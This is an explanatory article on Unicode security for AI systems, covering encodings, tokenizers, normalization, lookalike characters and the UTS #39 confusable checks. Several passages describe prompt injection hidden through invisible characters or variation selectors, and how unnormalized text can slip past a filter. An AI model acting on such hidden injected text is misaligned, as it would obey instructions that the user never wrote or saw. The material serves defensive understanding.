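# Unicode security in AI text handling: lookalike characters, bidirectional controls, invisible characters and normalization

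## How does a string of characters become what a person sees and what a model reads?

Nearly all modern software represents written text using Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number, including letters, Arabic vowel signs and emoji. Programs store and exchange these numbers rather than shapes. The Unicode Consortium, the California organization that maintains the standard, released the current version, 18.0, on September 16, 2026, as *The Unicode Standard* (2026).

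Unicode security deals with problems that arise because the numbers and the shapes do not match one to one. Different strings can look the same on a screen, a single string can look different in two programs, and some characters have no visible shape. Language models work with units called tokens rather than with shapes or Unicode's numbers. A person, a safety filter and a model can therefore each read the same message differently.

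### From bytes to shapes

Computers store everything as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, so text needs an agreed rule, called an encoding, for turning characters into bytes and back. Early encodings were small and often incompatible. ASCII, from around 1963, covers only 128 characters. Manufacturers used the other 128 byte values for whatever characters a market needed, such as Hebrew letters in Israel, according to the *Unicode Security Guide*. Text could become garbled when it moved between machines with different encodings. Unicode, first released as version 1.0 in 1991, put all the characters on one list.

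A character's number on that list is its code point, written in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix U+. The letter a is U+0061. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard's chapter on its design, gives the range as 0 to 10FFFF, or 1,114,112 possible code points.

Code points still have to be encoded as bytes. The most common encoding on the web is UTF-8, which *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies as an internet standard. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each code point: one up to U+007F (the old ASCII characters), two up to U+07FF, three up to U+FFFF and four above that (Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon University). A two-byte sequence follows the pattern 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx, where the eleven x's hold the code point in binary. The letter é is U+00E9, or 00011101001 in eleven binary digits, so its bytes are 11000011 10101001,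 or C3 A9 in hexadecimal.

What é looks like depends on the font, which is a collection of glyphs. A glyph is the shape that software draws for one or more code points, and the two don't always match one to one. An Arabic letter takes different glyphs at the start, middle and end of a word. The letters f and i may become one joined glyph. In italics, the Cyrillic letter п usually has different shapes in Russia and Serbia, although the code point is the same. The Unicode Consortium leaves glyphs to font makers and asks only that the result be legible, so two programs can draw the same text differently.

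Different code points can also share a shape. Most fonts draw Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron with little or no visible difference. The Unicode Consortium generally avoids duplicates, but it kept these three separate because they belong to different scripts (a script is a writing system's set of characters) and because many older encodings already distinguished them.

Software stores text in roughly the order someone types it, but may display it in a different order. In a line that mixes English and Hebrew, the Hebrew letters run from right to left on screen, even though the first letter of each word still comes first in memory.

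What a reader sees as one character can also be several code points. AI Engineer's *Tokenization*, an online teaching chapter, gives the example of the emoji of a woman at a laptop, which is one picture but three code points (a woman, an invisible joiner and a laptop) and eleven bytes in UTF-8. Software approximates these user-perceived characters with units called grapheme clusters. There is some dispute about how good the approximation is. The Unicode Consortium's annex on text segmentation describes grapheme clusters as "user-perceived characters", but in 2023 the Consortium received a proposal to drop that description on the grounds that it creates "unrealistic expectations".

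### From bytes to tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of whole numbers. A program called a tokenizer produces them by cutting the text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and replacing each token with that entry's number. The model then looks up a learned list of values for each number and computes with those. A token may be a word, part of a word, a space, or part of a character. In one OpenAI vocabulary, the string "2 + 2 = 4" becomes seven tokens, and both 2s get the number 17.

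Many current tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Training starts with text split into single bytes. The algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbors, joins them into a new token, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "the" with the space before it. The space joins with t, h joins with e, and then the two halves join. On new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the order it learned them. Before BPE is applied, a fixed rule usually cuts the text into chunks that are roughly words, a step called pre-tokenization. In ordinary BPE, joins never cross those cuts.

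Such a tokenizer can represent every character because it starts from bytes. The vocabulary of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, has about 200,000 tokens, far fewer than Unicode's 1.1 million code points. But it includes all 256 byte values, and UTF-8 turns any text into bytes, so a character that was absent from the training text can still be represented as a few byte tokens. Tokenizers without this fallback can lose text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen tokenizers, two of which lacked it. mBERT's tokenizer replaces unknown text with a marker, and TokenMonster skips text it cannot match.

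Tokenizers that can encode every character split rare ones into fragments. Cook (2025), in *chatgpt tokens and unicode*, found that the snowman ☃, which takes three bytes in UTF-8, becomes two tokens, 18107 and 225, so neither token is a whole character. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) gives an example from ordinary prose, the Ukrainian word обґрунтування ("justification"), in which the tokenizer of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS splits the letter ґ into two tokens of one byte each. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports that every letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three tokens if the training text contained too little of the script for the tokenizer to learn to join the bytes. A filter that works on whole characters therefore processes text in different units from a model that works on these fragments.

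### One letter, two strings

Among older standards, ISO/IEC 8859 encoded an accented letter as a single character, while ISO 5426 encoded it as a letter and a separate accent. Unicode supports both approaches, so é can be the single code point U+00E9 or a plain e, U+0065, followed by U+0301, a combining accent that attaches to the character before it.

| | Single code point | Letter plus accent |
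|---|---|---|
| On screen | é | é |
| Code points | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| Bytes in UTF-8 | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 |
| Chunks after GPT-2's or GPT-4's pre-tokenization | one | two |

Gorman and Pinter (2024) point out in *Don't Touch My Diacritics* that equivalent strings can look identical but compare as unequal, for example with Python's == operator. The Unicode Consortium says programs should always compare such strings as equal. An easy way to do this is to normalize both strings, or convert them to one standard form, before comparing them. The == operator doesn't do this, so the programmer has to add it. Mixed forms can also occur without an attacker. Gorman and Pinter found two encodings of the Hindi word for "flood" in the Hindi Dependency Treebank.

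Tokenizers can also split the two forms differently. Schmidt and colleagues examined the pre-tokenization rules of GPT-2 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models. Both rules group runs of letters into chunks, and Unicode does not class a combining accent as a letter, so the accent ends up in a different chunk from its e. The word "résumé" is one run of letters when each é is a single code point. When the accents are separate, GPT-2's rule splits it into four chunks: "re", an accent, "sume", and an accent. GPT-4's rule allows one non-letter at the front of a run of letters, so it attaches the first accent to "sume" instead of to the e it belongs to.

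Not every tokenizer does this. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a rule that keeps letters and their marks together, partly because GPT-2's rule also splits Hindi words at their vowel signs. Other tokenizers normalize the text first, so both forms of é produce the same tokens. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, four of the fourteen tokenizers normalize, including those of Qwen-3 and Aya, and ten do not, including those of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o. A byte-level tokenizer that does not change its input must give the two forms different tokens, because the tokens must encode different bytes.

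Less is known about how the newest commercial models tokenize text. Willison (2026), a software developer, reported that seven OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts. The models probably share a tokenizer, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. The matching counts do not show where that tokenizer splits é.

### The path of text through an AI system

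A message passes through roughly eight steps, listed below, though real systems skip some, repeat others or change their order.

1. **Receive.** The system takes in bytes from a user, a file, a web page or another program.
2. **Decode.** Software turns the bytes into code points. This is already less settled than it sounds, because decoders have no uniform behavior when bytes break the rules of UTF-8. The SEI lists decoders that substitute the replacement character U+FFFD, delete the offending bytes, guess at another encoding, or stop.
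3. **Normalize.** Software converts equivalent strings to one standard form.
4. **Filter.** A program checks the text against a list of patterns, or a classifier scores it. A classifier that is itself a language model has a tokenizer of its own, which may differ from the main model's.
5. **Tokenize.** The tokenizer turns the text into numbers. Normalization can happen here too, out of the filter's reach: *SentencePiece* (2018), a widely used tokenizer toolkit, normalizes its input by default.
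6. **Model.** The model computes on the tokens and produces new ones.
7. **Display.** Software turns the output tokens back into bytes and code points, arranges them in display order and draws glyphs. Fragments matter again at this point. If a program receives the bytes C3 and A9 in two separate pieces and decodes each alone, the user gets two replacement characters where é should be.
8. **Log.** The system stores a copy for later inspection. The copy may hold the bytes as they came in, the normalized text or only what the user saw, and these can differ.

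The filter checks code points at step 4. The model reads tokens at step 6, after any changes from step 5. The person sees glyphs at step 7, often on a separate branch of the path. For example, an email program draws a message on the screen, while an AI assistant receives the same message as text.

Suppose a privacy filter has to remove the name José from messages before they reach a model. The filter's list encodes é as the single code point U+00E9, but an unnormalized message arrives with e followed by U+0301, so the filter finds no match. If the model's tokenizer then normalizes the pair to U+00E9, the model receives the exact string on the list. A person who compares the message with the list sees the same four letters in both and cannot see why the filter failed.

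Giving a model an image of the text brings its input closer to what a person sees. Gorman and Pinter suggest that models that process rendered text may better handle invisible or nearly invisible differences, though they warn that any processing before rendering still needs care. An image would not help a model tell Latin o from Cyrillic o, because the two look alike when rendered.

The difference between what people see and what models receive matters most where text can steer a model. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can come from a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the user may not have written it or even seen it.

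Part of the difficulty lies in step 5, where a chat system converts the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, with markers for who is speaking. AI Engineer notes that these markers guide the model's interpretation but do not authenticate anyone. Willison (2026) reports that researchers call the underlying mechanism "role confusion" and expect defenses to remain a "whack-a-mole game" until models genuinely perceive roles. Prompt injection works in plain English, but Unicode adds ways to hide the injected text from the person or the filter while the model still receives it.

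### Four causes of trouble

Lookalike characters, or confusables, have different code points but look similar enough for a reader to mistake one for another. Bidirectional controls let scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew share a line with Latin text, but they can also make a string's display order misrepresent its stored order. Other invisible characters still take up code points, bytes and often tokens. Combining marks let one visible character consist of many code points, so the same visible character can be stored in more than one way. Normalization, the usual remedy for these duplicates, rewrites the string, and its stronger forms discard distinctions that can carry meaning.

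## What do the Unicode security reports cover, and how binding are they?

The Unicode Consortium covers all four causes in several documents, some more binding than others. A Unicode Technical Report (UTR) gives background and advice. A Unicode Technical Standard (UTS) sets requirements that software can claim to meet. A Unicode Standard Annex (UAX) is part of the Unicode Standard itself.

| Document | What it covers | Latest version |
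|---|---|---|
| UTR #36, Unicode Security Considerations | Security problems in general, visual and non-visual | Unmaintained since 2014 |
| UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms | Methods and data for detecting misleading identifiers | 18.0, August 2026 |
| UTS #55, Unicode Source Code Handling | Program code: language design, display and warnings | Version 2, January 2024 |
| UTS #46, Unicode IDNA Compatibility Processing | Domain names with characters outside ASCII | 18.0, 2026 |
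| UTS #58, Unicode Link Detection and Formatting | Finding and formatting web and email addresses in running text | 18.0, 2026 |
| UAX #9, Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm | Display order when text runs in both directions | 18.0, 2026 |
| UAX #15, Unicode Normalization Forms | Converting equivalent strings to one form | 18.0, 2026 |
| UAX #31, Unicode Identifiers and Syntax | Which strings can serve as identifiers | 18.0, 2026 |

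The security documents build on the annexes. For example, to test whether two names look alike, software that follows UTS #39 normalizes them as UAX #15 describes and puts them in display order using the rules in UAX #9.

### From advice to rules

Davis (2004), a co-founder of Unicode then at IBM, wrote the first draft of UTR #36 in October 2004, and the Consortium published the report in 2005. Domain names had been able to contain non-ASCII characters since 2003. The report opens with a fake citibank.com in which a Cyrillic letter replaces the c, so a customer who carefully checks the address bar still gives away a password. Cover Pages (2005), a news site, noted that the report was expected to "grow over time".

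A later draft of *Unicode Security Considerations* (Davis and Suignard, 2010) divides the problems into visual and non-visual ones. Visual problems depend on a person misreading a string, while non-visual problems arise inside software, for example when two programs decode the same faulty bytes differently. Some of its advice is about who should act. A domain registry can easily check whether a new name resembles a registered one because it already has the list, while a browser would have to check far too many combinations. This advice is useful to someone designing a system, but it isn't a requirement that a program can be tested against.

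The Consortium put the testable parts in UTS #39. The first version appeared on August 15, 2006, according to the current edition, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Hadley and Pournader, 2026). In 2012 the Consortium moved restriction levels, which grade how freely a name may mix scripts, from UTR #36 to UTS #39 and added two conformance clauses (*Proposed Update Unicode Technical Report #36, Unicode Security Considerations*, 2012).

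UTS #55 arose separately, after researchers disclosed in 2021 that bidirectional controls could make malicious source code look harmless to a reviewer. The Consortium then formed a Source Code Working Group, whose members also helped revise UTS #39 for Unicode 15.0 and 15.1. The first version of UTS #55 came out in 2023, and the second, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), came out in January 2024. It gives separate guidance to programming language designers, developers of code editors and review tools, and developers of compilers and other tools.

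Besides lookalikes and reordering, Leroy and Davis describe a danger from line breaks. Unicode has several characters that can end a line, and not every program recognizes all of them. In one example, a comment in a C program ends with U+2028, the line separator, and a safety check follows. An editor that treats U+2028 as a line break shows the reviewer the check on its own line. The compiler doesn't treat it as a line break, so it ignores the check as part of the comment.

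UTR #36 is now out of date. The Unicode Consortium states in its notice *Stabilized Technical Report* that it plans no further update. UTS #39, UTS #55 and UAX #31 have replaced some of the material, and the Consortium warns that the old recommendations may conflict with the newer ones or mislead in other ways. Yet Hadley and Pournader still tell readers of UTS #39 to become familiar with UTR #36 first, and refer them to it for advice on handling changes in the data. A developer who does so in 2026 starts with twelve-year-old advice. The newer standard is safer to follow where the documents disagree.

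### What a claim of conformance means

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode® 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (2026) lists the annexes as components of the Unicode Standard, along with the core specification, the code charts and a database of character properties. Software that claims to conform to Unicode must therefore meet the annex requirements that apply to it. A UTS is an independent specification, and Hadley and Pournader state that conformance to the Unicode Standard "does not imply conformance to any UTS". A program can display Arabic correctly, treat both forms of é as equal, conform fully to Unicode 18.0, and still accept a username that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters.

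Adopting UTS #39 is voluntary, and its clauses apply only to "an implementation claiming" to do something, so a product that makes no such claim can't violate them. Other specifications can make a UTS, or even an informative report such as UTR #36, binding on their own users by citing it as a requirement.

UTS #39 also lets developers claim conformance to some clauses without the others. It has separate clauses for identifier profiles (lists of the characters a name may contain), restriction levels, and the detection of confusable strings, mixed scripts, and digits from more than one number system. A product that "supports UTS #39" might therefore do no more than detect when a Bengali four, which looks like an 8, appears among ordinary digits.

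For each clause, the developer can follow the specification unchanged or depart from it and say exactly how. The developer must list the exact characters added to or removed from an identifier profile, list any changed mappings in the confusable data, and describe how any changes to the other detection methods affect their behavior. For example, the general profile restricts Cherokee letters because few people use the script, but a service for Cherokee speakers can allow them in usernames and still conform if it lists them.

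However, Hadley and Pournader say that characters from such limited-use scripts have not been a priority in the search for confusables, so lookalike detection may work less well for the newly allowed names. UTS #39 also sets no limit on the number of departures. A claim of conformance lets an outsider find out what a product checks, but it doesn't show that the checks are strict enough.

Some useful checks fall outside the general clauses. For example, Hadley and Pournader list a ban on more than four consecutive nonspacing marks (combining marks that take up no width of their own) as an optional enhancement. The email profile includes that limit, but only for the display name that can precede an address.

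### Data that change between versions

UTS #39 depends on data files that record judgments about which characters are in common use and which look alike. Those judgments change as the Consortium adds characters and receives corrections. Hadley and Pournader warn that stability "is never guaranteed between versions", although the Consortium maintains it where feasible.

The Unicode Consortium can restrict characters it previously allowed. In Unicode 15.0, it moved the zero width joiner and non-joiner from the general profile's allowed list to the restricted list. These invisible characters affect how neighboring letters connect, and some Persian words need the non-joiner to be spelled correctly. A Persian username that fit the profile under version 14.0 could therefore fail it under 15.0. Software can override the new status to keep accepting such names, but it has to declare the change.

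The rules can change along with the data. UTS #39 limits the non-joiner to certain contexts, even where software still permits it. The previous edition, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025), allowed marks such as Arabic vowel signs directly after a non-joiner that separates two letters that would otherwise join, but the 2026 edition does not.

Stored results need the most care because the data used to compute them can change between versions. Under UTS #39, two names are confusable if they have the same skeleton, an internal form computed from each name. Suppose a website stores the skeleton of every username so that it can reject lookalikes quickly. One version of the data maps a character X to Y, so the stored skeleton of a name containing X contains Y. The next version maps X to Z. When someone then applies for a lookalike of that name, the website computes a skeleton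 containing Z, which doesn't match the stored one, and accepts the lookalike.

The remedy, which Davis and Suignard require, is to recompute every stored skeleton whenever the Unicode version changes. The website has to keep the original names to do this, because it can't recover them from the skeletons. Recomputing may also give two existing accounts the same skeleton. Neither user has done anything wrong, so the website needs a policy for such cases before it updates. Two companies that want to exchange skeletons, say to block the same impersonators, must use the same Unicode version.

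A routine library update can change the Unicode version a program uses, and therefore which names the program treats as confusable. Many programs get their Unicode support from ICU, a software library that the Consortium maintains. ICU moved to Unicode 18 on October 27, 2026, according to *ICU 79 Released* (2026). An investigator who repeats a test with newer data may get a different result, so a log entry needs to include the string and the Unicode version, not only the words "suspicious string". UTS #55 requires anyone who claims conformance to identify the version they followed. The conformance clauses of UTS #39 do not, even though its data change more often.

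### Names, not prose

UTS #39 protects identifiers, strings that each refer to at most one thing in a given application. Hadley and Pournader say excluding a character from identifiers does not affect its use elsewhere, "such as for general text in documents". This limit matters for AI systems because most of what a language model reads is general text.

A web page that an AI assistant retrieves might contain prose, a link, an email address and some Python code. UTS #58 helps software find where the link and the email address begin and end. UTS #46 covers how to process the link's domain name, and UTS #39 provides tests for whether the domain name or the email address is misleading. UTS #55 covers the Python. None of these standards specifies which characters the prose may contain, though an injected instruction could be anywhere in it. They don't specify this for a user's prompt either.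 UTS #55 applies to text "meant to be interpreted as a computer language", which excludes a request in English even though a machine acts on it.

Developers can't apply the identifier rules to all text. The general profile does not allow spaces, so it would reject any sentence with more than one word. The confusable tests would also produce many false positives. Davis and Suignard warn in the 2025 edition that, even for identifiers, a search for names with a lookalike in another script is likely to flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

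### What Unicode documents have begun to say about AI

The Unicode Standard itself contains the relevant rules for general text. In 2026, the Consortium changed some of these rules, partly because of attacks on AI systems. The changes concern variation selectors, which are invisible characters that specify how the preceding character should look.

The discussion began with a different problem, how to label AI-written text. In 2025 the committee that decides on changes to Unicode reviewed a proposal for two control characters that would declare the use of AI in plain text. The committee generally agreed that such information belongs in markup, such as HTML. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, then reported that C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where content comes from, had designed its own scheme. It assigns one of Unicode's 256 variation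 selectors to each of the 256 possible byte values, so C2PA can attach a whole record to a text invisibly. Constable and Hadley suggest that the EU AI Act may have made the matter urgent, since it requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way.

They concluded that the scheme used valid characters in a way that did not conform to Unicode. But they acknowledged that the section on variation selectors did not explicitly mention conformance, and asked whether the standard was clear enough.

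*Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposes stricter wording. A character would count as a variation selector only if it directly followed a suitable visible character. Any other selector, such as the second of two in a row, would be "misplaced", and software should display it as a missing glyph, typically an empty box. The reasons given include "cross-prompt injection attacks", a term for prompt injection through outside material. A C2PA record would also appear as a row of boxes, because the rule depends on the selectors' position, not on what they encode.

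The Consortium announced the outcome that September in *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026). The new version clarifies which uses of variation selectors conform to the standard and recommends that software make other uses visible. The announcement cites research showing that sequences of variation selectors "can be used to attack modern AI applications".

The definitions are in the core standard, so they apply to anyone who claims conformance to Unicode 18.0, a far larger group than the users of UTS #39. But making misuse visible is only a recommendation, and it helps only when a person looks at the text. An AI agent that reads a web page without displaying it to anyone could still pass every hidden character to the model.

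## How can two different strings look alike, and how is the likeness detected?

Confusables occur across scripts, within a single script and among digits. The best-known cases cross scripts, like the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek o, so a word can mix scripts without any visible sign.

Within a script, words that look the same can be made of different characters. The Croatian word for summer, ljeto, is normally five code points, but only four if the writer uses U+01C9, a single character for lj. Leroy and Davis give the Devanagari example को, which a writer can also build from a sequence of vowel signs that Unicode advises against. The Arabic-Indic zero ٠ (U+0660) is easy to mistake for the zero used in Persian and Urdu, ۰ (U+06F0). Digits can also resemble letters, as 1 resembles l.

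### A loop that clears only a diagonal

Leroy and Davis show what one such letter can do in a C program. A function is supposed to set every number in a table to zero. An outer loop goes through the rows and counts them with a variable named i. For each row, an inner loop goes through the columns:

```
for (int і = 0; і < columns; ++і)
    row[i] = 0.0;
```

The і in the first line is Cyrillic (U+0456) and the i in the second is Latin (U+0069), so the compiler treats them as different variables. The inner loop counts columns with the Cyrillic variable but chooses the cell with the Latin one, which still holds the row number. It therefore clears the same cell repeatedly in each row (cell 0 in row 0, cell 1 in row 1, and so on), and the function clears only the table's diagonal.

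The program compiles because it declares both variables. A reviewer has no visible reason to object, because C lets an inner loop reuse a name and the same code would work correctly if it used only Latin letters.

The same mixture can arise by accident, so finding a lookalike doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Leroy and Davis describe a programmer who wants to name a class HTTPОтвет, which combines HTTP with the Russian word for "response". The programmer forgets to switch keyboards after HTTP, types "Otwe", notices the mistake and deletes back to the O, which looks right. The programmer then types the rest of the name in Cyrillic, leaving the O in Latin. When the programmer later types the intended name, the compiler reports an error whose cause isn't visible in the code.

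### Comparing skeletons

UTS #39 defines a test for visual likeness that a program can run. The test uses a data file, confusables.txt, that maps each listed character to a prototype, which is one or more characters that represent a shape. The prototype of Cyrillic с is Latin c, and the prototype of œ is the two letters o and e. Any character missing from the file is its own prototype. The blogger paultendo puts the number of mapped characters at about 6,565 in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

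For text that runs only from left to right, Hadley and Pournader define the skeleton of a string by four steps. (Text with right-to-left characters first has to be put in display order.)

1. Convert the string to NFD, the normalization form that splits é into e and a separate accent.
2. Remove all default ignorable characters, which normally have no visible shape.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
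4. Convert the result to NFD again, because the replacements can leave combining marks in a nonstandard order.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. For example, the Latin word "scope" has a Cyrillic lookalike, "ѕсоре":

| Latin string | Prototype | Cyrillic string | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (U+0073) | s | ѕ (U+0455) | s |
| c (U+0063) | c | с (U+0441) | c |
| o (U+006F) | o | о (U+043E) | o |
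| p (U+0070) | p | р (U+0440) | p |
| e (U+0065) | e | е (U+0435) | e |

Neither string contains accents or invisible characters, so only step 3 changes anything. Both skeletons are "scope", so the strings match. For other inputs, step 1 gives both encodings of é the same skeleton, and step 2 makes "scope" match a copy with an invisible character in the middle.

A program needs to look up each character only once, because the Consortium's file maps each character in a chain of lookalikes directly to the last one. For example, the Coptic letter ⲥ resembles the Greek symbol ϲ, which resembles Latin c, so the file maps ⲥ directly to c.

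A website that stores skeletons can check a new username with a single lookup, but skeletons shouldn't replace the usernames. The prototype of the digit 1 is the letter l, so "route1" would become "routel". Hadley and Pournader warn that skeletons can look like "a hodgepodge of different scripts" and may not be valid identifiers.

### Working out a string's script

The skeleton test compares two strings, but a program may have only one, such as a link in an email from an unknown sender. The program can still check whether that string mixes scripts.

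Unicode records which scripts use each character, and most letters have only one. Characters that many scripts share, such as the ordinary digits, count as belonging to every script. UTS #39 then adds codes for writing systems that normally combine scripts. Japanese, for example, combines Han characters, hiragana and katakana, so characters from all three also get the code Jpan. The result is the character's augmented script set, written here as A(c).

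The resolved script set of a string is the intersection of these sets, meaning the scripts that all its characters have in common. For a string X made of the characters c₁ to cₙ:

R(X) = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ)

The string is single-script if R(X) contains at least one script and mixed-script if R(X) is empty. Hadley and Pournader work through several examples, including these:

| String | Characters | Resolved script set | Result |
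|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Six Latin letters | {Latn, Hntl} | Single-script |
| СігсӀе | Six Cyrillic letters | {Cyrl} | Single-script |
| Сirсlе | Latin i, r and l; Cyrillic С, с and е | {Latn, Hntl} ∩ {Cyrl} = ∅ | Mixed-script |
| Circ1e | Five Latin letters and the digit 1 | {Latn, Hntl} ∩ all scripts = {Latn, Hntl} | Single-script |
| ねガ | One hiragana and one katakana character | {Hira, Jpan} ∩ {Kana, Jpan} = {Jpan} | Single-script |

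The check finds the Latin-Cyrillic mixture but misses both the fully Cyrillic string and the one with a digit in place of a letter. The extra codes are necessary because, without Jpan, the two sets in the Japanese example would have nothing in common, and the check would flag ordinary Japanese text.

The 2026 edition adds the code Hntl for traditional Han characters used with Latin letters. In the 2025 edition, the resolved script set of "Circle" is just {Latn}. The Chinese word for karaoke, 卡拉OK, mixes Han characters with Latin letters. Its resolved script set is empty under the 2025 definitions but {Hntl} under the 2026 definitions, so it now counts as single-script. A service that accepts only single-script names would therefore start to accept the word after updating to the 2026 definitions, even if its own policy stayed the same.

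### Three classes of confusable strings

UTS #39 uses resolved script sets to classify pairs of strings that have the same skeleton.

- **Single-script confusables** have at least one script in common. The two spellings of ljeto are an example, as are "Circle" and "Circ1e".
- **Mixed-script confusables** have no script in common. An example is "paypal" and "pаypаl", where the second string contains two Cyrillic letters.
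- **Whole-script confusables** are mixed-script confusables in which each string is single-script. "scope" and "ѕсоре" are an example.

Whole-script confusables are hard to find because neither string looks suspicious alone. "ѕсоре" is entirely Cyrillic, so it passes any check for mixed scripts. So does the variable in the C loop whose name is a single Cyrillic letter. A programming tool can find that variable by comparing its skeleton with the skeletons of the other names in the program.

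In program code, a check for mixed scripts can also flag legitimate names. The identifier HTTPОтвет mixes Latin and Cyrillic even when the programmer types it correctly, so the check flags both the correct name and a lookalike with a Latin O in place of the Cyrillic one. UTS #55 therefore specifies a separate check for chunks of an identifier, which allows a name to join words from different scripts.

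### Restriction levels and mixed numbers

Some services need to allow limited mixing of scripts, so UTS #39 defines six restriction levels. Each level accepts everything the stricter levels accept.

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | Strings of ASCII characters | Circ1e |
| 2. Single Script | Any single-script string | ѕсоре |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin with the scripts of Japanese or Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo (a phonetic script for Chinese) | Tシャツ (Japanese for "T-shirt") |
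| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other script in widespread use, except Cyrillic or Greek | Latin with Thai |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | Toys-Я-Us |
| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the service's identifier profile | C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 (with mathematical letters) |

Level 4 excludes Cyrillic and Greek, which share many letter shapes with Latin. A service that accepts names up to level 4 will therefore reject "pаypаl" if it contains Cyrillic letters.

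In the last example, C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾, five of the six characters are letters that Unicode encodes separately for mathematical formulas. These letters count as belonging to every script, so the string is single-script. The general profile of UTS #39 excludes them, so a service that uses the profile puts the string at level 6 instead of level 2.

A separate check detects strings that mix digits from different number systems. For each decimal digit, the program subtracts the digit's value from its code point to find the zero of the same number system. If it finds more than one zero, it flags the string. In "room1৪", for example, the last character is a Bengali four that looks like an 8. The ordinary 1 gives U+0031 − 1 = U+0030, and the Bengali four gives U+09EA − 4 = U+09E6, so the program flags the string.

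### Which check finds which lookalike

The following table applies all the checks to six lookalikes, using the general profile.

| Lookalike | Original | Mixed scripts? | Restriction level | Mixed numbers? | Same skeleton? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pаypаl (two Cyrillic letters) | paypal | Yes | 5 | No | Yes |
| ѕсоре (all Cyrillic) | scope | No | 2 | No | Yes |
| Circ1e | Circle | No | 1 | No | Yes |
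| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾 | Circle | No | 6 | No | Yes |
| room1৪ | room18 | Yes | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| ஶ்ரீ | ஸ்ரீ | No | 2 | No | No |

"Circ1e" passes at the strictest level, so limiting names to ASCII doesn't remove all lookalikes. "room1৪" passes at level 4, which allows Latin to mix with Bengali, and only the number check gives a service at that level a reason to reject it. The skeleton test finds five of the six, but only if the program has the original to compare with.

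No check detects the last pair, two ways to write the Tamil word shri. One starts with the letter U+0BB6 and the other with U+0BB8, which normally look quite different. But Hadley and Pournader report that the complete sequences look exactly the same on some very common platforms. The data file can map a single character to another character or to a sequence, but it can't record that two sequences look alike when their letters don't.

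Combining marks can cause a similar problem. If a writer adds a combining dot above (U+0307) to the letter i, the new dot can cover the existing one. The result looks like a plain i, but its skeleton still contains the extra mark. UTS #39 suggests forbidding such combinations as an optional check. It also suggests checking that all the characters in a name occur in the normal alphabet of at least one language.

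### How much a match means

Two strings can have the same skeleton without looking alike, partly because the test treats likeness as transitive. If X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X must match Z, even if X and Z look different. For example, the dotless letter ı and the ordinary i look different on their own but the same under an acute accent, which replaces the dot. The Consortium therefore treats them as equivalent. This gives the Turkish words kır ("countryside") and kir ("dirt") the same skeleton, although a Turkish reader can easily tell them apart.

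Hadley and Pournader acknowledge that the test is sometimes too inclusive. They mention the alternative of measuring numerically how close two characters look, but say it would take much more computation and more sophisticated data. It would also rule out the simple index of skeletons, because "close enough" is not transitive. For a large website, some false matches may be acceptable in exchange for a fast lookup. A service with many Turkish users might prefer to remove the mapping between ı and i and declare the change.

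Likeness also depends on the font. To gather some of the Consortium's data, Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs in the same font, and Mark Davis later did the same for Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies supplied more lists, some of them from native speakers of languages with different writing systems. The Consortium compared the candidates in common fonts, especially those that operating systems use for menus and address bars, and removed pairs that always looked different at common sizes.

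A pair can therefore stay on the list even if it looks alike in only a few fonts. Each line of the file holds a character, its prototype, an obsolete label that is always "MA", and a comment, so a program can't tell whether two characters look identical almost everywhere or only in one font at a small size.

A company could render the listed pairs in its own product's font and drop those that are easy to distinguish. But the shortened list would protect users only where they see names in that font. A username that is clear on the company's website could still mislead someone reading an email notification, where the recipient's software chooses the font.

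Whether two strings look alike depends on the reader as well as the font. Hadley and Pournader note that an accented letter may look much like the plain letter to someone who doesn't know what the accent means in that language. No single list of lookalike pairs can therefore be right for every reader.

### False alarms between Latin and Cyrillic

A program can check whether a string has any whole-script confusable without a second string to compare it with. In principle, it considers every string with the same skeleton, discards those that share a script with the string being checked, and tests whether any single-script string remains.

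This test is easy to trigger by accident because the data contain many mappings between Latin and Cyrillic characters. The English word "scope" triggers it because it has a Cyrillic lookalike. The Russian word сахар ("sugar") also triggers it because it looks like the Latin string "caxap", even though that isn't an English word.

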